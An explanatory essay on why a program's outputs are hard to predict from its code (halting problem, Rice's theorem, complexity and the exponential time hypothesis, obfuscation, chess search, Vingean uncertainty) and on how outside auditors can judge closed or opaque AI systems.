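# Predicting a program's outputs from its code, and judging closed systems that cannot be inspected

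## What does predicting a program mean, and who is an outsider?

A computer program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out one after another. The instructions do not change from run to run, so someone who has read a short program can predict what it will do in an easy case. In general, though, a programmer can know every line and still have no idea what the program will return on a particular input until it has run. People who see only the results have even less to go on, because different programs can return the same results. This difficulty led to a public dispute in 1997, when Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's machine Deep Blue and people argued over whether the machine had had human help. The same difficulty arises wherever an owner keeps a system's workings private and other people have to judge it, as they now have to judge the large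 AI systems of 2026.

### A program in four lines

The program below takes an even number greater than 2 and looks for two prime numbers that add up to it. (A prime is a whole number above 1 that nothing divides except 1 and itself.)

```
read n
p = 2
while p and n − p are not both prime:  p = p + 1
print p
```

The input is the number n that the user types in, and the output is the number that the last line prints. The program's stored state is p, which the machine holds in memory to keep track of how far it has got. If the input is 98, p climbs from 2 until it reaches 19, the first prime that leaves another prime (79) when subtracted from 98, so the program prints 19. If the input is 100, it prints 3, because 100 − 3 is 97, which is prime.

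The procedure, "go up from 2 until both numbers are prime", is the algorithm. It can be stated without giving its result for 98, and a programmer could write it in many languages. The four lines are source code, meaning text for people to read (a real computer would also need instructions for checking whether a number is prime). Processors work on numbers, so a program called a compiler translates source code into compiled code. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave an example of the machine's version. An instruction to add the number in position 6809 of the memory to the number in position 4302, and to put the result back in 4302, might appear as 6809430217, where the final 17 specifies the operation. Someone can therefore have a working copy of a program without having its source code.

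Turing also described a much simpler machine that shows what prediction requires. A wheel with three positions clicks round once a second. A lever on the outside can stop it, and a lamp lights when the wheel is in one particular position. The lever is the input, the wheel's position is the stored state and the lamp is the output. Two small tables describe the machine completely. Anyone who has them and knows the starting position and the lever's movements can work out when the lamp will be lit, as far ahead as they like. An onlooker who sees only a dark lamp cannot tell which of the two unlit positions the wheel is in.

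Turing thought this sort of prediction more feasible than predicting the physical universe, where a tiny error about the present can grow into a huge one later. A machine that jumps between clearly distinct states does not have that problem. But the computer then running at Manchester had, by Turing's count, about 10<sup>50,000</sup> possible states, so nobody could write out its table as one can for the wheel. A program is a compact substitute for such a table. The four lines above replace an endless list of inputs and answers, but a person or machine has to work out each answer.

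### Three things a person may want to predict

People often want to predict the specific output, such as the number the program prints for this n or the move a chess program makes in this position. Working out the number with a pencil takes a minute when n is 98 and is infeasible when n has forty digits, though a laptop can do it in a moment.

A property is a statement about a program's outputs on many or all inputs. For example, "Whatever the program prints is a prime number" is a property. A reader can verify it from the third line alone, because the loop ends only when p is prime. This reasoning covers every input, including forty-digit ones whose specific outputs the reader could never work out.

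Nobody has proved another property, "the program always prints something". If some even number n above 2 were not the sum of two primes, p would climb past n and keep increasing forever. So the property holds exactly if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742. A 2026 problem list from a workshop co-sponsored by the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) includes it among the big problems that will probably need new ideas. Anyone can check the program on 98, and nobody has found an even number on which it fails, but checking individual numbers doesn't prove that it works for all of them.

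Suppose we change the third line to require only that p and n − p each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (so 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3, would qualify). On 98 the altered program prints 18 instead of 19. The difference looks minor, but this version has been proved to always stop. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), reported in September that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had proved the weaker statement, while Goldbach's own conjecture was still open.

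One can also predict the eventual result, such as who wins the game. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and would guess the same next move whichever of them was to play, but he still expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city doesn't know which turns the friend will take, but can predict that they will reach the airport. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the onlooker and the passenger know the goal and are confident that the player or driver is good enough to reach it.

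One reader replied under the essay that there is nothing strange here. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without predicting when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people come in. Any system that corrects its actions as circumstances change will behave like this. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but we know how a thermostat works, whereas we know almost nothing about how Kasparov chooses his moves and have to rely on his record of past wins. The forecast that he will win is therefore only as good as that record, and it doesn't help us predict his next move.

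### Predicting and running a copy

Turing wrote, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," and he attributed this largely to calculating too little or too hastily. He thought that people who deny machines can surprise anyone wrongly assume that knowing a fact means knowing all its consequences. Someone who has read the four lines has, in a sense, all the facts about what happens with a forty-digit number, but still has to work out the consequences.

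The obvious way to work them out is to run a copy. Turing pointed out that a digital computer, given the table that describes another machine, can calculate what that machine will do, provided it has enough storage and is fast enough. This does give the answer, but it asks for a good deal:

- The code has to be the right code. One altered condition turned 19 into 18.
- The input and the stored state have to match exactly. If the original program is already under way on 98 and p happens to stand at 20, it will print 31, and a copy that starts from 2 will print 19.
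- There has to be enough computing time. A chess player with a perfect copy of the opponent's program, running on a slower computer, learns each move after it has appeared on the board.

Even then, a run gives the answer for only one input. Running the Goldbach program can never show that it always stops, and if it is still going after a week on some enormous number, the person watching can't tell whether it will stop in the next minute or never. There are proved limits on how far any general method could help with this. Prediction in a stricter sense means getting the answer with less work than the full run. Sometimes a little thought is enough. For example, the number that the original program prints is never more than half of n, because if a pair of primes adds up to n, the program reaches the smaller one first.

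A perfect copy of a program can also fail to match the original's output if the program is nondeterministic, meaning that it can give different outputs on the same input. Timing is a common cause. When two people press "buy" on the last concert ticket, the one whose request arrives a few milliseconds earlier gets it. Rounding can also change the output when a computer splits a sum among several processors, because it may not add the numbers in the same order each time. For example, a calculator that keeps only three significant digits gets 1000 if it adds 4 to 1000 twice, but 1010 if it adds the two 4s together first. Some programs contain a deliberate random element, like the shuffle button on a music player. Turing remarked that one can't normally detect such an element by watching the machine, because a program that makes its choices from the digits of π would look much the same.

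### Who the outsiders are, and what they can get at

An outsider is someone who did not build the system and has only the access that its owner grants or the law compels. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes a range from journalists and campaigners, who have no direct access, to outside auditors, who have formal access and safeguards against conflicts of interest. *AI auditing* (2024) instead classifies auditors by whether they have a contractual relationship with the company. Those with one are "internal", and those without one are "external" and typically struggle to get the necessary information. A firm the company hires is internal by that definition, but for the purpose of prediction it is still an outsider with better access, because it did not build the system.

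An auditor can have either independence or access without the other. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) compared audit systems in other industries, including inspections of nursing homes and children's toys, and found that all of them had some way to get confidential information. Such access had proved hard to obtain for AI products. The paper also cautioned that if the company picks and pays the auditor and sets the scope, the result may be no different in practice from the company checking itself.

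A taxi meter illustrates the main kinds of access. A passenger can take any trip and read the fare. This is black-box access, which allows someone only to send inputs and see outputs. A technician with the meter open on a bench has white-box access, so they can read its program and run it on trips nobody has taken. An inspector who never touches the meter but reads its calibration certificate and the manufacturer's test results has outside-the-box access, meaning access to records about the system. If the owner withholds the program and the records from the people who must judge the fares, the meter is a closed system.

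The first two terms come from software testing. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *black box testing* as testing that assumes no knowledge of a system's internal structure, and *White Box Testing* as testing that assumes explicit and substantial knowledge of it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies both terms to AI, along with "grey-box", also from software testing, for the many cases where an auditor sees some of the internals. The paper adds a term of its own, "outside-the-box", and counts source code among the outside-the-box records. That makes sense for a neural network, where the weights (numbers that the network learned in training) determine most of the behaviour and much of the code concerns how the developers produced them. For an ordinary program, the code is the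 system, and being able to read and run it is white-box access. How much access an auditor needs is disputed, but Casper and colleagues compare black-box evaluation to judging software without reading or changing its source code.

NIST defines a log broadly as a record of events within an organisation's systems and networks. The kind that matters most here is a record the system writes while it runs, showing the steps that led to an output. A taxi meter's log might list the distance covered, the seconds spent waiting and the tariff in force. Many meters charge for time in traffic, so a passenger who takes the same route twice may pay different fares. The meter can seem nondeterministic to a passenger who didn't count traffic as an input. The log would show the cause only if it were complete and unaltered, and the owner usually keeps it.

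### Closed and opaque

A system is closed when somebody withholds its workings, and opaque when people cannot understand its workings even with full access to them. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) call these deliberate opacity and technical inscrutability, and they think the debate over "black box" AI has paid too much attention to the second. One of their examples is the lottery that assigns New York City's pupils to schools. It combines priority rules with random numbers, which is not hard to understand, but parents cannot see the process. Officials cite trade secrecy and the fear that parents would game the system. Cofone and Strandburg accept that such reasons are sometimes good, but they worry that people can also use them to hide error or bias, and that the people giving them are the ones disclosure would expose.

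An extreme case of the reverse occurred in mathematics in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reported the next day that the proof was 17 million lines of public code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No human-readable version existed. Alpöge's attempt at one had passed 250,000 pages, and according to Garud (2026), in *KI soll berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik gelöst haben*, he did not yet fully understand the proof himself. Nothing was withheld, and the code had already passed several independent checks. Outsiders could confirm that the proof was correct only because they had the code, and they still could not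 explain why it worked.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), following the sociologist Jenna Burrell, treats opacity as depending on both the system and its user. The four-line program is opaque to someone who has never seen code. A large neural network can be opaque even to an expert who understands how each part works, because it has too many weights for a person to go through.

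Secrecy and opacity call for different remedies. A court order or a contract can give outsiders access to a closed system, but it can't make an opaque system intelligible. Opacity doesn't excuse secrecy either. Cofone and Strandburg argue that an owner can disclose a lot of useful information even about a system nobody fully understands, such as what data went into it and how its errors differ between groups of people. An outsider therefore needs to find out how much of a particular system's behaviour they can predict, and which claims about it they can test with the access they have.

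## Can a program's output be known without running it?

Sometimes it can, and easily. The program below adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
read n
total = 0
while n > 0:  total = total + n, then n = n − 1
print total
```

A loop that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n repeats a million times when n is 1,000,000. The first and last numbers add up to n + 1, as do the second and second-last, and so on inwards, so the total is n(n + 1)/2. This formula gives the same result as the loop for every n. When n is 1,000,000, one multiplication and one halving give 500,000,500,000.

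The next program is about as short:

```
read n
while n is not 1:
    if n is even:  n = n / 2
    otherwise:     n = 3n + 1
print "done"
```

Starting from 7, n goes through 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before reaching 1, which takes 16 steps. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, while starting from 27 takes 111 and n gets as high as 9,232. Nobody has found a simple formula for the number of steps, or proved the Collatz conjecture, which says that the program always stops. Angeltveit (2026) wrote in February, in *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture*, that a proof seemed out of reach with current techniques. AI has solved many old problems since then, but this one was still open at the start of December, when theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested on the mathematics server Mathstodon that it was perhaps the hardest open conjecture that is simple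 to explain.

Even so, people know a good deal about this program without running it on every number. A number of the form 4a + 1 above 1, such as 5, 9 or 13, goes to 12a + 4, then 6a + 2, then 3a + 1, which is smaller than the original number. If every smaller number reaches 1, this one does too. The same reasoning applies to even numbers, which shrink at the first step. These two cases cover three-quarters of all numbers, and Angeltveit's method uses more elaborate shortcuts of the same sort. To check every number up to 2<sup>40</sup> (about 1.1 trillion), his program had to examine only 757 million of them individually, which took 21 seconds on one processor core. Others had already checked every number below 2<sup>71</sup>.

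Other results cover many inputs at once. ProofAtlas, a site that collects computer-checked mathematics, lists a proof by Lech Mazur that, up to any large enough limit, at least some fixed fraction of the starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. This bound grows slowly, from about 145 steps at a million to about 290 at a trillion. The proof leaves open whether some number never reaches 1.

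### The halting problem

Settling the Collatz conjecture would take a proof about one program. One might hope instead for a general tool that reads any program and reports whether it will stop. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed in 1936 that no such tool can exist, a result that *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, an essay on the theory of verification, calls the first theorem of computer science. In its usual modern form the argument goes like this:

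1. Suppose someone has written a program H. Given the text of any program and any input for it, H always finishes and prints the correct verdict, "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Write a new program G that contains H. G reads the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text. If the verdict is "halts", G goes into an endless loop. If the verdict is "runs forever", G stops.
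3. Now run G with G's own text as the input. If H's verdict on this case is "halts", G loops forever and the verdict is wrong. If the verdict is "runs forever", G stops and the verdict is wrong again.
4. H was supposed to be right every time, so there is no such H.

A program can take its own text as input, as when a compiler compiles its own source code. The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so it also rules out methods nobody has thought of yet.

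As with the Goldbach program, watching a run can confirm that a program halts but never that it runs forever. Even a small program can take a very long time to halt. The size of one of Turing's theoretical machines can be measured by its number of control states, which play the part of its program. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* notes that a machine with just six states stops only after more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps. If a method could calculate the longest that any halting machine of a given size can run, one could run a machine for that long and, if it was still going, conclude that it would never stop. That would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

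### From halting to every other property

Rice's theorem shows that no tool can determine for every program whether it always prints the square of its input, even though this may seem more modest than determining whether it halts. The course notes *Rice's theorem* describe finding out what a program does from its source code as "either trivial or impossible". The proof is a reduction, which shows how such a tool could also be used to solve the halting problem.

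Suppose somebody has a checker that correctly decides, for any program, whether it always prints the square of its input. Take any program M and input x for which we would like to know whether M halts. Write this wrapper:

```
read z
run M on x, and ignore whatever it prints
print z × z
```

If M halts on x, the wrapper reaches its last line and prints the square of z, whatever z is. Otherwise, it prints nothing. The wrapper therefore has the property exactly when M halts on x. Giving its text to the checker would settle whether M halts, without anyone running the wrapper. No tool can determine whether M halts on x for every M and x, so the checker can't exist.

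The same trick works for any property of a program's outputs that some programs have and others lack. If a program that prints nothing lacks the property, the last line can be replaced with a program that has it. Some properties, such as never printing a negative number, hold for a program that prints nothing. The last line should then be a program that lacks the property, in this example one that prints a negative number, and the verdict "lacks the property" means that M halts.

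### What the two theorems leave open

Both theorems show that no single method can be right about every program. The program a given method gets wrong may be a contrived one like G, and the theorems don't imply that most programs are hard to analyse. It is easy to see that the summing loop stops, for example, because n falls by 1 each time round and the loop ends when n reaches 0.

Rice's theorem also covers only what a program outputs, not how it computes that output. Arbital's *Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program halts within five steps, which is easy to decide by running it for five steps.

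Some programs, however, can't be settled by the usual methods of proof. Mathematicians generally work from a standard list of axioms called ZFC. A program can list the theorems that follow from these axioms and stop if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, this program never stops, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's the axioms can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the program runs forever either. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* describes a version about as long as 100 to 200 lines of Python. Someone who accepts stronger axioms can prove that it runs forever, so the essay goes a little too far in concluding that mathematics isn't powerful enough to settle what the program does. Still, a person can have the complete code of a fairly short program and be unable to prove from the standard axioms that it never stops, even though nearly every mathematician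 believes that it doesn't.

Real computers have limited memory, unlike Turing's theoretical machines, so whether their programs halt is decidable in principle. A machine with n bits of memory, including those that record its place in the program, has 2<sup>n</sup> possible states. If it receives no new input and makes no random choices, each state determines the next. Within 2<sup>n</sup> steps it must either halt or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same cycle forever. With 3 bits, this takes at most 8 steps. With 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of text, the limit is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use except for very small machines.

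Rice's theorem doesn't seem to support the claim that the only way to predict what a program will do in a particular case is to run it, though people often cite it for this. Arbital draws roughly this conclusion from the theorem, saying that in general we can do no better than run the program. One blogger who had made a similar claim deleted the reference to Rice's theorem after a specialist in programming languages objected. Running a program is enough to find out what it will print today, on a given input, within a fixed number of steps, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to that question. The theorem does cover questions such as whether a program prints squares for every input, but running the program isn't a general way to answer them. The claim about single predictions is about whether any method is faster than running the program, and it needs a different theorem.

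### Is there a faster way than running it?

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. It repeats the halting argument with a time limit. Suppose a predictor could determine, for any program and input, whether the program stops within a million steps, and never needed more than half a million steps to do so. We could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction. If the prediction is "stops in time", the program runs for another million steps. If the prediction is "doesn't stop in time", the program stops at once, having used not much more than half a million steps. The predictor is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

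This sketch ignores the extra work of simulating one machine on another, so the actual theorem is somewhat weaker. It shows, for example, that some problems can be solved in about n<sup>3</sup> steps on inputs of length n, but not in about n<sup>2</sup>. Therefore, no general way to find a program's output is much faster than running the program.

*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* argues that studying a program on some inputs doesn't help in general with the others. An interpreter, for example, runs whatever program it receives as input, so its behaviour on one input may have nothing to do with its behaviour on the next.

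But these statements are again about all programs at once. An individual program may have a huge shortcut, such as the formula n(n + 1)/2 for a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility concerns individual programs. A process is irreducible if there is no way to find its outcome with substantially less work than going through its steps. Wolfram thinks irreducibility is common, even among very simple programs and in nature.

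Wolfram's favourite example, Rule 30, starts with a row of squares that are all white except one, and adds rows below it. The colour of each new square depends on the three nearest squares in the row above. The new square is black if the upper-left square is black and the other two are white, or if the upper-left square is white and at least one of the other two is black. The column containing the original black square begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and it looks like a series of coin tosses. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about the problem, nobody can yet prove whether this column ever starts repeating. Wolfram has offered prizes for answers to this and related questions, including whether working out the nth square in the column must take at least about n steps.

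Under Rule 90, which looks as simple as Rule 30, a new square is black if exactly one of its upper-left and upper-right neighbours is black. The pattern is symmetrical about the middle, so the two neighbours that determine each middle square always match, and every middle square after the first is white. We can therefore predict the billionth one without producing any rows. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for Rule 30's middle column, but that doesn't prove there isn't one. The time hierarchy theorem proves that some problems have no large shortcut, but it is only conjectured that Rule 30 is irreducible and that irreducibility is widespread.

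### Working backwards from an output

A person may also want to know whether any input makes a program produce a certain output, such as an error message or a payment to the wrong account. Running the program on one input may be quick, but there may be far too many inputs to try. Similarly, it is easy to multiply 89 by 97 and get 8,633, but harder to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633.

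The standard form of this question is satisfiability, or SAT. Consider the formula

(a or b) and (not-a or c) and (not-b or not-c)

where each letter can be true or false. Making a and c true and b false makes the whole formula true. Checking that takes a moment, but with n letters there are 2<sup>n</sup> combinations to choose from. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 why SAT matters so much. Take a program, a limit on the length of its input, a limit on its running time, and an output. One can write a formula, not unmanageably long, that has a solution exactly when some input within those limits produces that output. A fast method for SAT would therefore be a fast method for working backwards through any program of reasonable running time.

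The class NP contains problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, and the class P contains those that are quick to solve. ("Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and that every other problem in NP can be translated into it. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives another example, finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Tens of thousands of such problems are equivalent, so either all of them have fast solutions or none do. Whether they do is the P versus NP question, which was still open when Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026.

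Many theorists had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which dates from 1999 and is stronger than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three letters in each bracket. Under ETH, every method for solving 3-SAT formulas with n letters needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero, so each extra letter multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that ETH is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2 to the power of n·log log n/√(log n) steps, leaving out constants and smaller factors. The number of steps still grows enormously, but the factor for each extra letter falls towards 1 as formulas get longer. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with a separate refutation, which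 one of the company's Claude models had found.

Researchers had used the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) to show that many other problems are hard, including finding groups of mutual friends, but those arguments no longer work. A new general result also applies to working backwards from an output. If a program runs for T steps and makes choices along the way, finding out whether any series of choices makes it output yes takes somewhat less than the expected exponential time.

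The refutation changes nothing in practice yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm just tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> letters and brackets. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such a formula. Practical SAT solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning, which guesses values and, when it reaches a contradiction, records the combination responsible to avoid repeating it. This often succeeds on large formulas from real engineering problems, although it can take exponential time on others. Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm would never beat this method.

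Even a proof that P = NP would leave the halting problem undecidable, because SAT deals only with bounded inputs and running times.

### Proving things about particular programs

Programmers get useful guarantees despite Rice's theorem by not requiring a perfect verdict on every program. A type checker, for example, makes sure before a program runs that it never tries to do things like multiply a number by a word. Suppose one branch of a program returns the number 5 and the other returns the word "five", and which branch runs depends on whether the Collatz procedure stops. A strict type checker rejects the program because the branches return different types, without trying to settle the Collatz conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the checker has rejected a harmless program, but every program that passes is free of this kind of error.

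Other tools for static analysis, which means examining code without running it, make different compromises. *Rice's theorem* says that the ones in actual use sometimes miss errors and sometimes report errors that aren't there. If a tool never misses errors of a certain kind, a clean report proves that the program has none of them. Otherwise, a clean report is only some evidence that the program has none.

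A more expensive approach is for people to write the proof themselves and have a computer check it. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the central program that controls what all the others may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what a precise specification says. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines. It covers every input, which testing could never do, but it assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code worked correctly. (Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors.)

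AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. *Who Watches the Watchers* reports that ten AI agents working on their own wrote a version of the widely used compression library zlib in Lean, a proof-checking language, and proved it correct. A proof still covers only what its specification mentions. One tester found two faults in software with Lean proofs, both outside the proved code. The first let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no one had written a specification to rule out. The second was in the supporting software that runs Lean programs.

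The proof checker is also a program, and it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The proof was invalid and exploited a fault in the kernel, the small core of Lean that makes the final check on whether a proof is correct. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a plainly false statement, and that they issued a fix within an hour of the report. According to the release note from Lean (2026), a separate checker, nanoda, did not have this fault, but Kumar had shown how to exploit a different one in nanoda at the same time. This is a reason to use several independent checkers and keep them up to date, but not much reason to doubt ordinary proofs, since the exploit took deliberate effort.

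### Publishing code that nobody can read

An outsider can analyse a program in these ways only if the owner shows them the code. Program obfuscation aims to avoid the choice between secrecy and disclosure by publishing a scrambled version that anyone can run but nobody can understand. Commercial tools rename variables and make the order of the instructions harder to follow, which slows readers down but doesn't guarantee that they will fail to understand the program.

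In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Boaz Barak and six colleagues studied whether scrambling a program's code can be guaranteed to hide how it works. Under their strictest standard, someone holding the scrambled code should learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by choosing inputs and observing the program's outputs. The researchers proved that no method can meet this standard for every program.

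The proof, like the halting argument, gives a program its own text as input. The program contains a long secret password and a long secret reply, and it has two modes. In the first mode, it prints the reply if the input is the password, and 0 otherwise. In the second mode, it takes the text of a program as input, runs that program on the password for a limited time, and prints 1 if the result is the secret reply.

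Someone with only black-box access cannot tell whether the program contains a real password, because they would have to guess it. Someone with the code, however badly scrambled, can find out without understanding any of it by feeding the program's first mode into its second. The program then prints 1, which shows that there is a real password inside and that the first mode isn't a dummy that always prints 0. This test reveals only one fact, but Barak and colleagues went on to construct programs whose original source code can be recovered from any working copy, scrambled or not.

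These programs are also contrived, and the result doesn't show that every program's secrets can be recovered from its code. The same paper proposed a weaker standard, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which one a scrambled version came from. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this under assumptions that cryptographers then considered well founded. The known constructions have been far too slow for ordinary software. If they become practical, an owner could publish code that lets outsiders reproduce a disputed output on their own computers without revealing the reasons for it.

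### Can AI models predict what code will print?

Researchers have measured how well language models predict a program's output from its code, without running it. CRUXEval, a standard test introduced by Alex Gu and colleagues in January 2024, consists of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines each. A model has to give a function's output for a particular input, or find an input that produces a particular output. The best result at the time came from OpenAI's GPT-4, which got 81% of the outputs and 75% of the inputs right when it wrote out its reasoning first. Models have improved so much in the almost three years since then that these scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

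The test also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is predicting programs that need a lot of computation. Its functions were selected so that a careful person could work through them on paper. A model that writes out the value of each variable line by line is in effect running the program slowly. A model that recognises the formula for the summing loop can skip a million steps, but on the Collatz program starting from 27, it has to go through all 111 steps unless it has memorised the answer. The time hierarchy theorem implies that no model that works for a fixed amount of time can be right about all programs that run for much longer. A model with access to a computer can run the program instead.

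## Why does knowing the algorithm not reveal the next move?

The basic algorithm of a classic chess program is easy to describe. The program looks ahead through its possible moves and the opponent's replies, scores each position it reaches, and chooses the move that guarantees the best score whatever the opponent does. Programmers call this minimax because one player tries to maximise the score and the other tries to minimise it.

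A program might look only two moves ahead, its own and the opponent's. It can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. Higher numbers are better for the program.

| Program's move | Value after one reply | Value after the other reply | What the opponent will allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 2 |

The program plays A because a sensible opponent would answer B with the reply that leads to 2. If that 2 were a 4, B would guarantee 4, and the program would play B by the same rule. Someone who knows the rule but not whether that position is worth 2 or 4 can't predict the move. In a real game, the position may never have occurred before, so nobody knows its value until the program works it out.

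Changing the 9 to 900 would not affect the choice. Once the program has calculated that A guarantees 3 and that one reply to B leads to 2, it can reject B without examining the other reply. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan estimates that a typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, and that the best possible pruning reduces the effective number to about six. With 35 choices at every turn, looking twelve single moves ahead would mean about 3.4 billion billion lines of play. Pruning to six choices would reduce this to about 2 billion.

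The values come mainly from counting pieces. A pawn is worth 100 points, a knight or bishop 300 to 350, a rook around 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000. The program then adjusts the total for features such as an exposed king or an advanced pawn. A small change in one adjustment can change which of two nearly equal moves ranks higher.

The result also depends on where the program stops searching. Regan gives a position in which White can come out of a series of exchanges a bishop and a knight ahead. A program that stops there might score the position at 600 or 700 points for White, which usually means a win. But Black then has a quiet king move that attacks both pieces and wins one of them, and the game is a draw. White can also delay the exchanges with a string of checks, which may push Black's king move beyond the program's search depth. The value given to such a position can vary widely between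 programs, and also within one program when it searches to a different depth or has a different amount of memory for storing analysed positions. To predict the move, a person therefore needs to know the program's exact settings as well as its rule.

### Deep Blue's 22.7 billion positions

Deep Blue grew out of ChipTest and Deep Thought, two machines that students at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1980s. They examined 500,000 to 700,000 positions a second. In 1988 Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, and part of the team soon moved to IBM. The version of Deep Blue that played Kasparov in 1997 had 480 chess chips, processors built only to search chess positions, and it evaluated positions using more than 8,000 features.

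Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, gives the speed of each chip as 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. At that speed, all 480 chips together would examine about a billion a second, but the machine couldn't keep every chip busy and averaged 126 million in its longer searches. At that average, Deep Blue examined about 22.7 billion positions (126 million × 180 seconds) in three minutes, a typical time for one move in a serious game.

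A person who checked one position a second, without sleeping, would need about 719 years to do the same. But working through each position by hand could take even longer. According to Hsu, an ordinary computer could need up to 40,000 instructions to process a single position, and at one instruction a second the job could take up to 29 million years. Each step would be simple enough for a patient clerk to do. Deep Blue's makers knew the full procedure, but they still had to wait for the machine to produce the move.

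None of this proves that finding the move requires examining 22.7 billion positions. A grandmaster often picks the same move after considering very few, so shortcuts exist, although nobody has one that always works. Regan describes a theorem about chess on larger boards. For any program that runs in a limited amount of memory, one can set up a position, on a big enough board with enough extra pieces, that is a win exactly if the program finishes with a particular answer. A fast way to judge all such positions would therefore be a fast way to predict all such programs. The theorem is about boards of ever-increasing size, so it does not apply to the ordinary 8 × 8 board.

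### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky has a different argument, which starts from how well the machine plays and not from how much it calculates. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site that he helped to found, applies it to Deep Blue. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Suppose that Deep Blue's makers could tell, in any position and in time to use the answer, exactly which move it would play.
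2. They could then sit down at a board and play that move themselves.
3. Anyone who always plays Deep Blue's moves plays as well as Deep Blue.
4. None of the makers could play that well.
5. So they could not predict all its moves.

Deep Blue's makers did know that it would try to win, and they had good reason to expect it to beat almost anyone. As a program gets stronger, an onlooker can be more confident that it will win but less confident about its next move. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge had wanted to write about the first human with artificially raised intelligence, but an editor rejected an attempt at a similar story, saying, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

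Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue to show that this isn't plain ignorance. Before each move, an onlooker writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move. An onlooker with no idea might give 5% to each of 20 moves. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using those percentages. The onlooker's forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but the onlooker expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly.

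The difference arises because the onlooker can't always recognise a bad move. Suppose that at each turn the onlooker gives a 2% chance to a move that loses the queen in a way too deep for the onlooker to see. Deep Blue's search detects the loss, so it avoids the move. RandomBlue plays such a move one time in fifty, and over 40 turns it has a 55% chance of doing so at least once. If Deep Blue makes a move the onlooker thought very unlikely, it has probably found something the onlooker missed, and the onlooker's prospects are worse than they seemed. The same move from RandomBlue is more likely to be a blunder.

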